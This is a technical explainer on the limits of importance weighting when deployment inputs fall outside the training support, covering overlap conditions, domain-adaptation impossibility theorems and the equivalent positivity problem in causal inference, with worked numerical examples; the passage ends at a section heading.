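# When deployment inputs fall outside the training data: the limits of importance weighting

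## What importance weighting does and what it leaves out

Importance weighting is a statistical correction for training data drawn from a different population than the one where a model will be used. The two populations seldom have the same make-up. For example, one hospital might train a diagnostic model on its own patients, and a second hospital with older patients might then use it. Importance weighting gives some training examples more weight and others less, so that the reweighted data have the same mix as the population where the model will be used. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the method to importance sampling, a technique from the early 1950s for computing averages by simulation, and credits Shimodaira (2000) with the version for prediction problems.

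Importance weighting can only reweight existing records. If the second hospital also treats children and the first never did, there are no children's records to reweight. The estimate then leaves out the model's performance on children, no matter how many adult records the first hospital collects.

### Two distributions, one model

The training distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs a model is trained on, and the deployment distribution is that of the inputs it receives in use. Many papers call these the source and target distributions. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in training and q(x) its probability in deployment. For continuous inputs, p and q are densities. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with positive probability or density.

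A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For the error rate, the loss is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. The risk of a model is its average loss under a given distribution, so the same model has a training risk and a deployment risk. People about to use a model care about its deployment risk, but they usually lack labelled examples from deployment.

If the training and deployment distributions are the same, the average loss on a fresh labelled sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk. If they differ, some assumption has to connect them. The usual assumption is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes between training and deployment but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*,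 illustrate it with hospitals whose patients differ in demographic composition while the relation between symptoms and disease is the same everywhere. Under covariate shift, a fixed model has the same average loss r(x) at a given input x in both distributions, and only the frequency of x changes.

### The identity, and the step that needs overlap

The deployment risk is the sum of q(x) r(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives the whole method in one line:

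Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · r(x)

Importance weighting rewrites the average loss over deployment, where there are no labels, as a weighted average over the training distribution, where there are labels. The weight on an input x is w(x) = q(x) / p(x), where q is the deployment density and p is the training density. To estimate the deployment loss, an analyst multiplies the loss on each of n labelled training examples by that example's weight and averages the results.

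Dividing by p(x) can break the identity if some input has q(x) above zero but p(x) equal to zero. The left side includes a term for that input, but the right side averages only over inputs that training can produce, so the two sides can differ. The identity therefore requires overlap, meaning that every input possible in deployment was also possible in training. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) states this formally as the requirement that any set with probability zero under the sampling distribution also has probability zero under the target.

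Authors differ slightly on how much overlap importance weighting needs. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, require it only where the function being averaged is non-zero, so an uncovered input does no harm if the model's loss there is exactly zero. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make the stronger requirement that the training density stay above some fixed floor at every deployment input. They say importance weighting cannot be applied without modification when there is no such floor, and they regard missing coverage as typical of high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

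### Four ways the supports can relate

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, classify distribution shifts by how the training and test supports overlap. They define support on pairs of input and label, but under covariate shift it is enough to compare the inputs, because an input that both distributions can produce has the same possible labels in each. Some of their experiments, in which a model must tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, illustrate the harder cases.

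- Equal supports: the same inputs are possible in both, in different proportions.
- Training wider: training contains everything deployment can produce, and more besides.
- Deployment wider: the model trains on the digits 0 to 3 and meets all ten.
- Partial overlap: the model trains on 0 to 3 and meets 2 to 9, so its zeros and ones are of no use and it has never seen a 4.

If the digits are about equally common, 60% of deployment inputs fall outside the training data when deployment is wider than training, and 75% do when the two only partly overlap.

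Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the deployment risk for every model when the training support equals or contains the deployment support. Training examples outside the deployment support get zero weight, because q(x) is zero there, so they don't bias the objective, but they do make estimates somewhat less precise. Thomas and Brunskill give a small example. Training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2, deployment inputs are uniform on 0 to 1, and the quantity to average equals 1 throughout the deployment range. The weighted estimate is then twice the fraction of the sample that falls below 1. If six of ten draws fall there, the estimate is 1.2, whereas a plain average of those six draws would be exactly 1. The weighted estimate also averages to 1 over many samples.

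The other two relations are where the method goes wrong. Split the deployment inputs into a covered region, inside the training support, and an uncovered region outside it, and let α be the share of deployment inputs that are covered. Then

deployment risk = α · (average loss on covered inputs) + (1 − α) · (average loss on uncovered inputs)

and the weighted objective equals the first term alone. Fang and colleagues conclude that when deployment is wider, or the overlap is partial, the weighted objective is strictly smaller than the true risk for every model, provided the loss is always positive. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, meets the proviso: it reaches zero only if the model puts probability exactly 1 on the right label, and a model with finite outputs never does. For the error rate, which can be zero, "smaller" weakens to "no larger".

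Leaving out part of the loss can only make a model look better than it is. Whether the omission also harms a model trained on the weighted objective depends on the problem. Fang and colleagues built two toy problems out of four coloured squares. In one, the omission does no harm, and in the other, accuracy falls to 50%.

### An example with three kinds of image

Suppose a classifier works on images from a roadside camera. Its labelled images are 80% day and 20% dusk, with none from night. In use, it receives 30% day, 30% dusk and 40% night images. The classifier gets 5% of the labelled day images and 20% of the labelled dusk images wrong.

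| Image type | Training share | Deployment share | Weight | Error rate | Contribution to the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 5% | 0.015 |
| Dusk | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.060 |
| Night | 0 | 0.4 | undefined | unknown | none |

The weighted estimate is 0.075, lower than the unweighted archive error rate of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Deployment has relatively more of the hard dusk images, so weighting should have raised the estimate. The estimate fell instead because the sum counts 40% of the deployment images as having no errors.

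The true deployment risk is 0.075 + 0.4e, where e is the error rate on night images. The archive provides no information about e, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0.075, if the model makes no errors at night, to 0.475, if it is always wrong. The upper bound exists only because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Missing inputs do not produce infinite weights

The importance-weighted estimate does not blow up when the training data contain no night images, so it does not reveal the problem. The weight of a night image would be 0.4 divided by 0, but the analyst computes weights only for training examples, and none of those is a night image. Fang and colleagues likewise note that the weights are ill-defined on the uncovered region, while the weighting procedure itself remains well-defined. The procedure steadily returns 0.075, and a larger archive only makes that estimate more precise.

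Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analyzed the same failure in recommender system logs. Such a system shows a user one of many products and records the reward, perhaps a click, for that product only. To estimate how a new selection rule would have done, engineers weight each logged reward by the new rule's probability of choosing that product divided by the old rule's. The uncovered region consists of products the old rule never showed. They prove that the weighted estimate is off by exactly the average reward the new rule would have earned from those products. They stress that this error is bias, and that the usual remedies for high variance, such as capping large weights, do not fix it.

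Plain weighting drops the terms for products the old rule never showed, which amounts to giving them a reward of zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible score, so this steers the learner away from those products. When Sachdeva and colleagues changed the scale to run from −1 to 0, learning by plain weighting got much worse. The change doesn't affect which product is better, but it makes zero the best possible score, as it always is for a loss.

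Huge weights are a sign of a different problem. Suppose the archive does contain night images, one in every 10,000. Overlap now holds and the identity is exact. Each night image has a weight of about 0.4 / 0.0001 = 4,000. About nine times in ten, a sample of 1,000 archive images contains no night image, and the estimate is near 0.075 as before. Nearly all the other samples contain exactly one, and if the model gets it wrong, the estimate rises to about 4.075, an error rate of more than 400%. The estimate is correct when averaged over many samples, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off.

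This is a practical violation of overlap, meaning that the case can occur in the data but is too rare to estimate from. The archive with no night images has a structural violation, where the case cannot occur. Practical violations vary in severity. In *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017), deployment inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training inputs follow one with mean −1 and standard deviation γ. Both densities are positive everywhere, so overlap holds for any γ. The variance of the weights is about 1.7 when γ = 1, above 40 when γ = 0.8, and infinite once γ falls to about 0.71. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), a weighted classifier converges only if the average squared weight is finite.

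Importance weighting can still work when the weights have no upper limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of training inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and a deployment density of −log x. The weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. But the average squared weight is only 2, and a weight above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 training draws, so weighting should work reliably in this case.

Statisticians usually flatten highly variable weights, for instance by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1. As *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains, a smaller λ pulls the weights towards one, which lowers the variance but weakens the correction. The best λ depends on factors the analyst does not know in advance, such as the noise level and how heavy-tailed the weights are. Flattening can keep a night image with a weight of 4,000 from dominating an estimate, but it cannot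 help when the archive contains no night images, because there are no such weights to flatten.

### What the average weight gives away

The weights in the camera example do contain a warning. Their average over the archive is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6, but importance weights average 1 when the training data cover all deployment inputs. Kouw and colleagues derive this standard result by multiplying q(x) / p(x) by p(x), cancelling, and summing q(x) over all inputs. The cancellation is valid only where p(x) is not zero. Without overlap, the sum therefore runs over the covered region only, and the average weight equals α, the covered share of deployment. An average of 0.6 means that 40% of the deployment images are of a kind the archive could not contain.

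Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for recommender logs in general, the expected average weight and the share of the new rule's choices that fall on never-shown products add up to 1. This check is unnecessary with three kinds of image, because anyone can see the empty row. It becomes useful with millions of products and users, where nobody can list the gaps, because calculating the average weight requires only the logged choices and their probabilities.

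Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, gives the same identity for neural samplers, which are models that learn to draw random points from a distribution known only through a formula. The average weight of a sampler's draws falls short of 1 by exactly the fraction of the target that the sampler never visits. Xu also shows that a sampler that reaches every region, but in badly wrong proportions, still has an average weight of exactly 1. The spread of the weights can detect this imbalance.

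All of this assumes that the analyst knows the true ratio, including its constants, and often nobody does. The usual fix is to divide the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n, because any unknown constant factor in the ratio then cancels. In the camera example this means dividing 0.075 by 0.6, which gives 0.125. The rescaled weights are 0.625 for day and 2.5 for dusk. They average 1 by construction, so their average can no longer serve as a warning. The result, 12.5%, is exactly the error rate on the day and dusk images in deployment. It equals the error rate on *all* deployment images only if the model also gets 12.5% of the night images wrong, which nobody has checked.

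Weights estimated from data also tend not to show when the training data miss part of the deployment distribution. One common method in Kimura and Hino's survey chooses weights that bring the training distribution as close as possible to the deployment distribution. The reweighted distribution must sum to 1, so the weights average 1 even when some deployment inputs fall outside the training data. In their experiments, Kouw and colleagues fit one bell curve to the training inputs and another to the deployment inputs, and use the ratio as the weight. A bell curve is positive everywhere, so the fitted distributions overlap even where the real ones do not.

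The effective sample size, the standard check on weights, does not reveal the missing inputs either. It compares a weighted sample with an unweighted one, and as a fraction it reaches its maximum of 1 when all the weights are equal. Xu tested a target with eight separate clusters in 16 dimensions, using a sampler that reproduced one cluster perfectly and ignored the other seven. The effective sample size was between 0.98 and 1.00 across runs, although 87% of the target was missing. For samplers that Xu trained in the ordinary way and that had settled on two of the eight clusters, it was 0.91 to 0.97, with 78% to 87% of the target missing. The same can happen in the camera example. If the archive is half day and half dusk images, both weights are 0.6 and the effective sample size is 1, but the archive still has no night images, which make up 40% of deployment images.

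Kouw and colleagues steady the estimate by subtracting a multiple of the gap between the observed average weight and 1. With overlap, the adjustment is sound because the expected weight is 1 and the gap is only sampling noise. In the camera example, the gap is −0.4 and will not shrink with more data. Their formula for the best multiple gives 0.25, so the adjusted estimate is 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.175. The same archive has now yielded error estimates of 7.5%, 12.5% and 17.5%, which differ only in the night-time error rate they imply (0, 12.5% and 25%, respectively).

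Even when the ratio is known, the average weight in a finite sample is noisy. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends it as one of three diagnostics, alongside effective sample size and the width of the confidence interval. In the paper's simulated example, all three indicate a problem when the new rule differs greatly from the old one. The number of records needed to estimate the uncovered share depends on the probability of the rarest logged choice. If that probability was 1%, a guarantee proved by Sachdeva and colleagues requires about 7.4 million records to estimate the share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Such guarantees are loose, and far fewer records are often enough. But an average weight below 1 does not show which kind of violation caused it. In the archive with one night image per 10,000, nine in ten samples of 1,000 images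 also have an average weight of about 0.6. To tell that archive from one with no night images, an analyst has to know how the camera operators collected the data.

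## Why no reweighting can recover the missing risk

The three error estimates from the camera archive differed only in the night-time error rate each implied. Neither a better weighting formula nor any other method that uses the same data can show which is right, because two worlds can produce identical archives and still have different deployment risks.

### Two worlds, one archive

Suppose the roadside classifier decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. In world A, it is right about every night image. World B has the same images and the same day and dusk labels, but every night image has the opposite label, so the classifier is wrong about all of them. The deployment risk is 0.075 in world A and 0.475 in world B.

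An archive consists of inputs drawn from the training distribution p, each labelled by the world's labelling rule. The probability of drawing the inputs x₁, …, xₙ is p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ), which is the same in both worlds. The two rules agree wherever p(x) is above zero, so they also give these inputs the same labels. Every possible archive therefore has the same probability in world A as in world B. Adding unlabelled images from deployment does not change this, because their probabilities depend only on q, which is also the same in both worlds.

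Given the same archive, any method of estimating the risk returns the same number in both worlds. If the method uses random numbers, its estimates have the same distribution in both. The true risks are 0.4 apart, so the estimate is off by at least 0.2 in one of the worlds. This applies to every form of importance weighting, because the weights depend on p and q, or on estimates of them from the inputs, and those are the same in both worlds. A larger archive doesn't help, because the argument holds for any size. In statistical terms, the deployment risk is not identified, meaning that the distribution of the observable data does not determine it.

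Training a new classifier runs into the same problem. Any label it gives a night image is right in exactly one of the two worlds. Its night-time error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Night images are 40% of deployment, so the deployment risk is at least 0.2 in one of the worlds. In general, with two labels and a covered share α, no algorithm can guarantee a deployment risk below (1 − α)/2.

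Covariate shift holds in both worlds because the training distribution has no label probabilities for night images to compare with those in deployment. The assumption justifies importance weighting on covered inputs but does not restrict the labels of uncovered ones.

### The four squares

Fang and colleagues turn this argument into an experiment with coloured squares. The inputs are points in a two-by-two grid of squares, and the model predicts whether a point is red or blue. Training covers only the two left squares, red at the top and blue at the bottom. Deployment covers all four squares equally. In the striped world, the right squares are also red above blue, while in the checkerboard world they are blue above red.

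Each left square has probability 1/2 in training and 1/4 in deployment, so every training point gets a weight of 1/2. The weighted loss is half the unweighted loss, so the same models minimize both. Any model that gets the left squares right is optimal, whatever it predicts on the right. Fang and colleagues assume that the model extends what it has learned in the simplest way, with one horizontal boundary across the whole grid. That model is right everywhere in the striped world and 50% accurate in the checkerboard world. When they trained a neural network with importance weighting on 200 points from the left squares, it did very well in the striped world and failed in the checkerboard world.

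For any model that gets the left squares right, the accuracies in the two worlds add up to 150%, so the problem is not specific to the horizontal boundary. An algorithm that preferred checkerboards would score 100% in the checkerboard world and 50% in the striped one, and one that coloured the right squares at random would average 75% in both.

The experiment also included four labelled validation points, one in each square, which the weighting method used only to set the weights. Two of those points lay in the right-hand squares, so their labels distinguished the two worlds. In the checkerboard world, a model trained on the four validation points alone beat the weighted model with its 200 training points.

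### The impossibility theorems

Extra assumptions might rule out one of the two worlds. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined the assumptions most common in the theory of the time. In their model, an algorithm receives labelled examples from the training distribution (Q in their notation) and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution (P), and returns a binary classifier. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, its deployment error is at most slightly above that of the best classifier in some fixed class. A set of assumptions suffices if a single algorithm succeeds on every problem that satisfies them, with sample sizes that depend only on the required accuracy and confidence.

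They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift, the usual assumption behind importance weighting.
- Similar inputs: take any two classifiers in the class, and the set of inputs on which they disagree. That set has nearly the same probability in training and deployment.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in the class has a low error in both training and deployment.

Earlier work had shown that an algorithm that only fits the training data will succeed in deployment if the two input distributions are similar and a single classifier does well on both. This is because a classifier's errors in training and deployment differ by at most the distance between the input distributions plus the combined error of the best joint classifier. The covariate shift assumption isn't needed in this case. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it cannot replace either of the other two assumptions.

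Their examples use threshold classifiers on the line from 0 to 1, which assign 1 to every input below some threshold and 0 to the rest. Two such classifiers disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, so the distance between two input distributions depends only on how much probability each gives to intervals.

Suppose training uses the odd-numbered points in an evenly spaced row, all labeled 0, and deployment uses the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. No input occurs in both, so covariate shift holds. The number of odd points in any interval differs from the number of even points by at most one. With 1,000 points of each kind, no interval's probability differs by more than 1/1000 between training and deployment, and adding more points makes the difference as small as one likes. A classifier that predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it fits training perfectly if the threshold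 is below all the points, and fits deployment perfectly if it is above them all. But any such classifier with no training errors gets at least 999 of the 1,000 deployment points wrong.

No threshold does well on both sets of points, so there is no good joint classifier. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because the data would have been the same if the even points had the label 0 instead. For any sample, an algorithm's deployment errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so its error is at least 1/2 under one of them. Since this holds for every sample, under at least one of the labellings the algorithm has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

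Ben-David and colleagues prove this for any class of classifiers that is simple relative to the number of possible inputs. In their example, only the labelling rule depends on the algorithm or the sample size. The training and deployment distributions stay fixed, so collecting more data from them does not solve the problem. The example also shows that a distance computed through a class of classifiers can be close to zero even when the two distributions have no inputs in common.

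### When reweighting helps in one world and ruins the other

A second construction targets reweighting itself. When its one free parameter is 0.1, training inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label is 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1.

An algorithm that fits a threshold to the unweighted training data picks 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth of the inputs, while a threshold of 1 would be wrong on the fifth between 0.7 and 0.9. The threshold of 0.7 labels every deployment input 0. Reweighting moves all the weight to training examples above 0.9, which are labeled 1, so the algorithm picks a threshold of 1 and labels every deployment input 1. This cuts the deployment error from 100% to zero if the true deployment labels are all 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0.

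In the simplest version of the example, deployment labels of 0 violate covariate shift, because training examples in the same interval have the label 1. The proof of the theorem avoids this by interleaving the points again. Between 0.9 and 1, training uses only odd points and deployment only even ones, so the two share no inputs and covariate shift holds whichever label the even points have. In either case, some threshold has a combined error of at most 0.2, and a smaller parameter makes that error as low as one likes. Every algorithm still fails under one of the two labellings, even though covariate shift holds and a good joint classifier exists. The input distributions are far apart here, since this interval contains all of the deployment distribution but only a tenth of the training distribution.

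In the interleaved version, the true importance weights would all be zero, because no training point can occur in deployment. Their average would also be zero, which would reveal the problem. But Ben-David and colleagues analyze a method, proposed by Mansour and others in 2009, that matches the two sets of inputs using weights with a fixed total, so the average weight can't reveal the problem. The method measures the match by intervals, and by that measure the odd points above 0.9 match the deployment inputs almost perfectly.

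These are worst-case results. They show that covariate shift permits a labelling that defeats the algorithm, but they do not show that such labellings are common, and few people would expect real labels to alternate between neighbouring points. Ben-David and colleagues note that adapting a model to new data clearly works in practice. They conclude that some other relation between training and deployment must explain the successes, and that researchers still need to formulate it in terms an expert on the task could judge. The theorems assume that the algorithm must label every input, so they do not cover classifiers that may abstain.

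### Overlap in name only

Ben-David and colleagues argue that requiring overlap, which the interleaved points violate, would not solve the problem. Giving every missing point a tiny training probability would satisfy the requirement without changing the outcome. If the missing points have a combined training probability of one in a million, about 99% of archives with 10,000 examples contain none of them, and those archives are equally probable in both worlds.

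This is a practical violation of overlap, and a large enough archive would include the missing points. But no archive size is large enough for every such problem, because the training probability of the missing points can be arbitrarily small. Assuming only overlap in addition to covariate shift therefore does not give a guarantee.

A stronger requirement is that every input be at least half as probable in training as in deployment, so that no importance weight exceeds 2. Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that learning can require enormous samples even under this requirement. Their lower bound holds even when the algorithm only has to choose between always answering 0 and always answering 1, and one of the two is guaranteed to be perfect in deployment. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that a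 single labelled example from deployment would show which one is correct.

Without that example, no algorithm can achieve an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ on all such problems if the labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

where N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. For an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a million possible inputs require at least 775 samples. Black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, and the bound is then above 10¹⁵⁰.

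A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Training inputs are uniform over N possibilities, a random half of which have label 1 and the rest label 0. Deployment inputs are uniform over one of the halves, so the right answer is always 1 or always 0. A learner can tell which half it is from the unlabelled deployment inputs only if at least one of them also appears in the labelled training sample. With s training examples and t deployment inputs, the expected number of matches is s × t / N. This equals one when s and t are both √N, which is a thousand of each for a million possible inputs.

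The true weights in this case are 2 for inputs in the deployment half and 0 for the rest. Anyone who knew them could get the answer from the first training example with a weight of 2, so the samples are needed to learn the weights. Ben-David (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that, in general, learning the ratio at each input may take unrealistically many deployment inputs.

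Smooth labels reduce the number of samples needed, though not always by enough. If the inputs have d features, each between 0 and 1, and the label cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, Ben-David and Urner's lower bound has (L + 1)ᵈ in place of N. With L = 3 and the same accuracy and confidence, the bound is about 812,000 samples for 20 features and about 850 billion for 40.

However, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where most of the sample can consist of unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled examples. The number of labelled training examples needed is then roughly the same as in an ordinary learning problem. One of their algorithms divides the input space into small boxes, discards the training examples in any box where no deployment input has landed, and fits a classifier to the rest.

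### What unlabelled deployment inputs reveal

Redko and colleagues report a theorem by Ben-David, Urner and Shalev-Shwartz in which an algorithm needs unlabelled deployment inputs to choose a good classifier. The theorem is built on an example with three points on a line. The two end points have label 1, the middle point has label 0, and each has a third of the training probability. Deployment uses only the middle point and one of the ends, each half the time. The algorithm must split the line with a single cut, which can separate the middle from either end but not from both. Without deployment inputs, the algorithm cannot know which end deployment will use, so any cut it chooses has an error of at least 50% in one of the two cases. A few unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to choose the right cut.

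Unlabelled deployment inputs show how much of deployment falls outside the training data. In the camera example, unlabelled images show that 40% of deployment happens at night. But they do not narrow the range of possible risks, because the night images could have any labels and still appear just as often.

Measuring the uncovered share is harder when the inputs aren't sorted into a few types. Statistical tests can detect that two samples come from different distributions, but Fang and colleagues point out that these tests give a positive result whenever the inputs have shifted, whether or not the supports differ. Ben-David and colleagues add that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the two samples are unlikely to share any. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift, so the data cannot refute that assumption. To estimate the uncovered share, an analyst has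 to decide which inputs are similar enough to count as the same, as the algorithm with the boxes does.

### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard problems that rarely arise. They start instead from a prior, a probability distribution over combinations of a training distribution, a deployment distribution and a labelling rule. The data eliminate every labelling rule that conflicts with an observed label. The remaining rules, weighted by their probability given the data, determine a probability for each label at each deployment input.

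Dong and colleagues define posterior target label uncertainty as the entropy of a deployment input's label under the posterior, averaged over the deployment inputs. With two labels, the entropy is 0 bits if the label is certain and 1 bit if both labels are equally likely. They prove that every algorithm has an average error of at least U²/4 + e², where U is this uncertainty in bits and e is the lowest error that any algorithm can achieve on average under the prior. U can stay above zero even with unlimited data, because an algorithm then learns only the training distribution, the deployment distribution and the labels on the training support.

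Their measure distinguishes easy gaps in the data from hard ones. In one of their examples, a straight line through the centre of a circle separates the two labels, and every direction of the line is equally likely beforehand. Training covers the lower-right quarter of the circle. If deployment covers the upper-left quarter, the uncertainty is zero because points on opposite sides of the centre always have opposite labels, so a perfect classifier is possible even though no input occurs in both distributions. If deployment covers the upper-right quarter and all the training labels are the same, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits (0.5 in the paper's natural-logarithm units). The best achievable error is then 25%, above the guaranteed minimum of about 19%. Importance weighting has no usable examples in either case.

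Unlabelled deployment inputs can even help determine the labels if the prior links the two. In another of their examples, deployment inputs lie on a line segment, and the prior guarantees that the boundary between the labels passes through its middle. The training inputs lie on a different segment. One labelled training example shows which side of the boundary has which label, and the deployment inputs show where the middle is, so the error approaches zero as the number of deployment inputs grows. The link between inputs and labels is an additional assumption that covariate shift does not imply.

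The dependence on the prior is also the measure's main weakness. If an analyst considers the striped and checkerboard worlds equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit on the right squares and 0 on the left, or 0.5 on average, and the best achievable error is 25%. An analyst who gives the striped world a probability of 99% gets an average uncertainty of 0.04 bits and a best achievable error of 0.5%. Points from the left squares, however many there are, don't change either analyst's probabilities, because both worlds give those points the same probability. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify a prior precisely, but they expect it to be feasible in some cases, such as when both distributions come from graphical models with a common structure.

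## The same problem in causal inference: positivity

Medical researchers who use hospital records to estimate the effect of a treatment face the same kind of gap. The records show how treated patients fared, but the researchers want to know how all patients would fare with the treatment. If doctors never give it to a certain kind of patient, no record shows what it would do for them. Statisticians call the condition that rules this out positivity, and it is the same as the overlap condition.

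### Potential outcomes and the propensity score

Thrombolysis is a drug treatment that dissolves the blood clots behind many strokes. Each stroke patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Each outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Researchers see only one of the two outcomes for any patient. The average treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population.

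*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that current guidelines generally rule out thrombolysis more than 24 hours after the stroke. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 patients, with these invented results:

| Arrival after stroke | Patients | Treated | Propensity score | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
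|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 500 | 400 | 0.8 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 to 24 hours | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 40% | 35% |
| After 24 hours | 100 | 0 | 0 | unknown | 30% |

The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics (covariates) x receives the treatment. The only covariate here is arrival time.

In this registry, 64% of treated patients and 37% of untreated patients recovered. But most of the treated patients arrived early, and early arrivals do better even without the drug. To separate the effect of the drug from that of early arrival, researchers usually assume unconfoundedness, which means that among patients with the same covariates, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. They can then use the 100 untreated early arrivals to estimate how the 400 treated ones would have fared without the drug.

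Positivity is the separate assumption that every kind of patient has a nonzero chance of receiving each treatment under study. Comparing the drug with no drug across the whole registry requires every patient's propensity score to be above 0 and below 1, but the score is 0 for patients who arrive after 24 hours.

### Inverse probability weighting is importance weighting

Inverse probability weighting counts each treated patient 1/e(x) times. The 400 treated early arrivals count 1.25 times each, so they represent all 500 early arrivals. The 100 treated patients from the middle group count four times each, so they represent 400 patients. The estimated recovery rate if everyone received the drug is (280 × 1.25 + 40 × 4) / 1,000 = 51%.

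This is importance weighting from the treated group to the whole population. Let m(x) be the average of Y(1) among patients with covariates x. Under unconfoundedness, it is the same for treated patients as for everyone else with those covariates. The recovery rate with universal treatment is the sum of P(x) m(x) over all x, but the treated patients' covariates follow P(x | treated) instead of P(x). The importance weight is therefore P(x) / P(x | treated). By Bayes' rule, P(x | treated) = e(x) P(x) / P(treated), so

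w(x) = P(treated) / e(x)

Half the patients received the drug, so the weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Averaging the weighted outcomes over the 500 treated patients gives 51% again. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) uses the same equivalence to adapt a method for covariate shift to predict a patient's outcome under a treatment they did not receive.

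| Importance weighting | Causal inference | Stroke registry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Covariates | Arrival time |
| Training distribution | Covariates of the treated group | 80% early, 20% middle |
| Deployment distribution | Covariates of the whole population | 50% early, 40% middle, 10% late |
| Covariate shift | Unconfoundedness | Drug choice unrelated to prognosis, given arrival time |
| Overlap | Positivity | Fails for late arrivals |
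| Uncovered region | Patients with a propensity score of 0 | Arrivals after 24 hours |

The registry has no treated late arrivals, just as the camera archive had no night images. If a share r of late arrivals would recover with the drug, the true recovery rate under universal treatment is 51% plus a tenth of r, so it could be anywhere from 51% to 61%. The weighted estimate sets r to zero, the worst possible result for the drug, just as it did for products that the recommender system never showed.

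Some patients in every group went without the drug, so the untreated side has no gap. Weighting the untreated patients by 1 / (1 − e(x)) gives a recovery rate of 42%. The estimated effect of the drug is therefore 9 percentage points, while the true effect could be from 9 to 19. The estimate of 9 is right only if the drug would prevent recovery in every late patient, including the 30% who recover without it.

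### Structural and practical violations

The 24-hour rule produces a structural violation, because patients who arrive late cannot receive the drug under the guidelines. Medical records can have practical violations too. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (2025) considers patients in poor health, whom doctors nearly always treat. Repeated visits make this worse. If such a patient has a 5% chance of staying untreated at each visit, the chance over three visits is 1 in 8,000. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, use the terms deterministic and stochastic for a similar distinction.

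Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, warn that either kind of violation can bias an estimate with or without raising its variance. Porter's 2011 dissertation, *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, which has a chapter based closely on that paper, explains that the variance can fall as the bias grows when the number of patients with a large weight drops from a few to none.

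Porter measured the effect of a practical violation in simulations with 1,000 patients, two covariates and a true treatment effect of 1. When every patient's chance of treatment was between 0.48 and 0.92, the average inverse probability weighting estimate over 250 samples was off by only 0.006. When the chances ran from 0.001 to almost 1, the average estimate was too high by 0.54. Patients with high covariate values had better outcomes and nearly always received the treatment. Many samples had too few untreated patients of this kind, so the estimated outcome without treatment was too low. The estimates Porter lists from ten of these samples range from −0.47 to 2.75, yet the usual formula gave each a standard error of only about 0.2.

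Analysts often respond by capping the weights. When Porter kept the estimated chances between 0.025 and 0.975, so that no weight exceeded 40, the variance fell from 0.69 to 0.09. But the bias doubled to 1.08, and the mean squared error, which combines the two, rose from 0.99 to 1.26, so an analyst who looked only at the variance would have wrongly thought that capping helped.

### A simulation check, and what it found in HIV data

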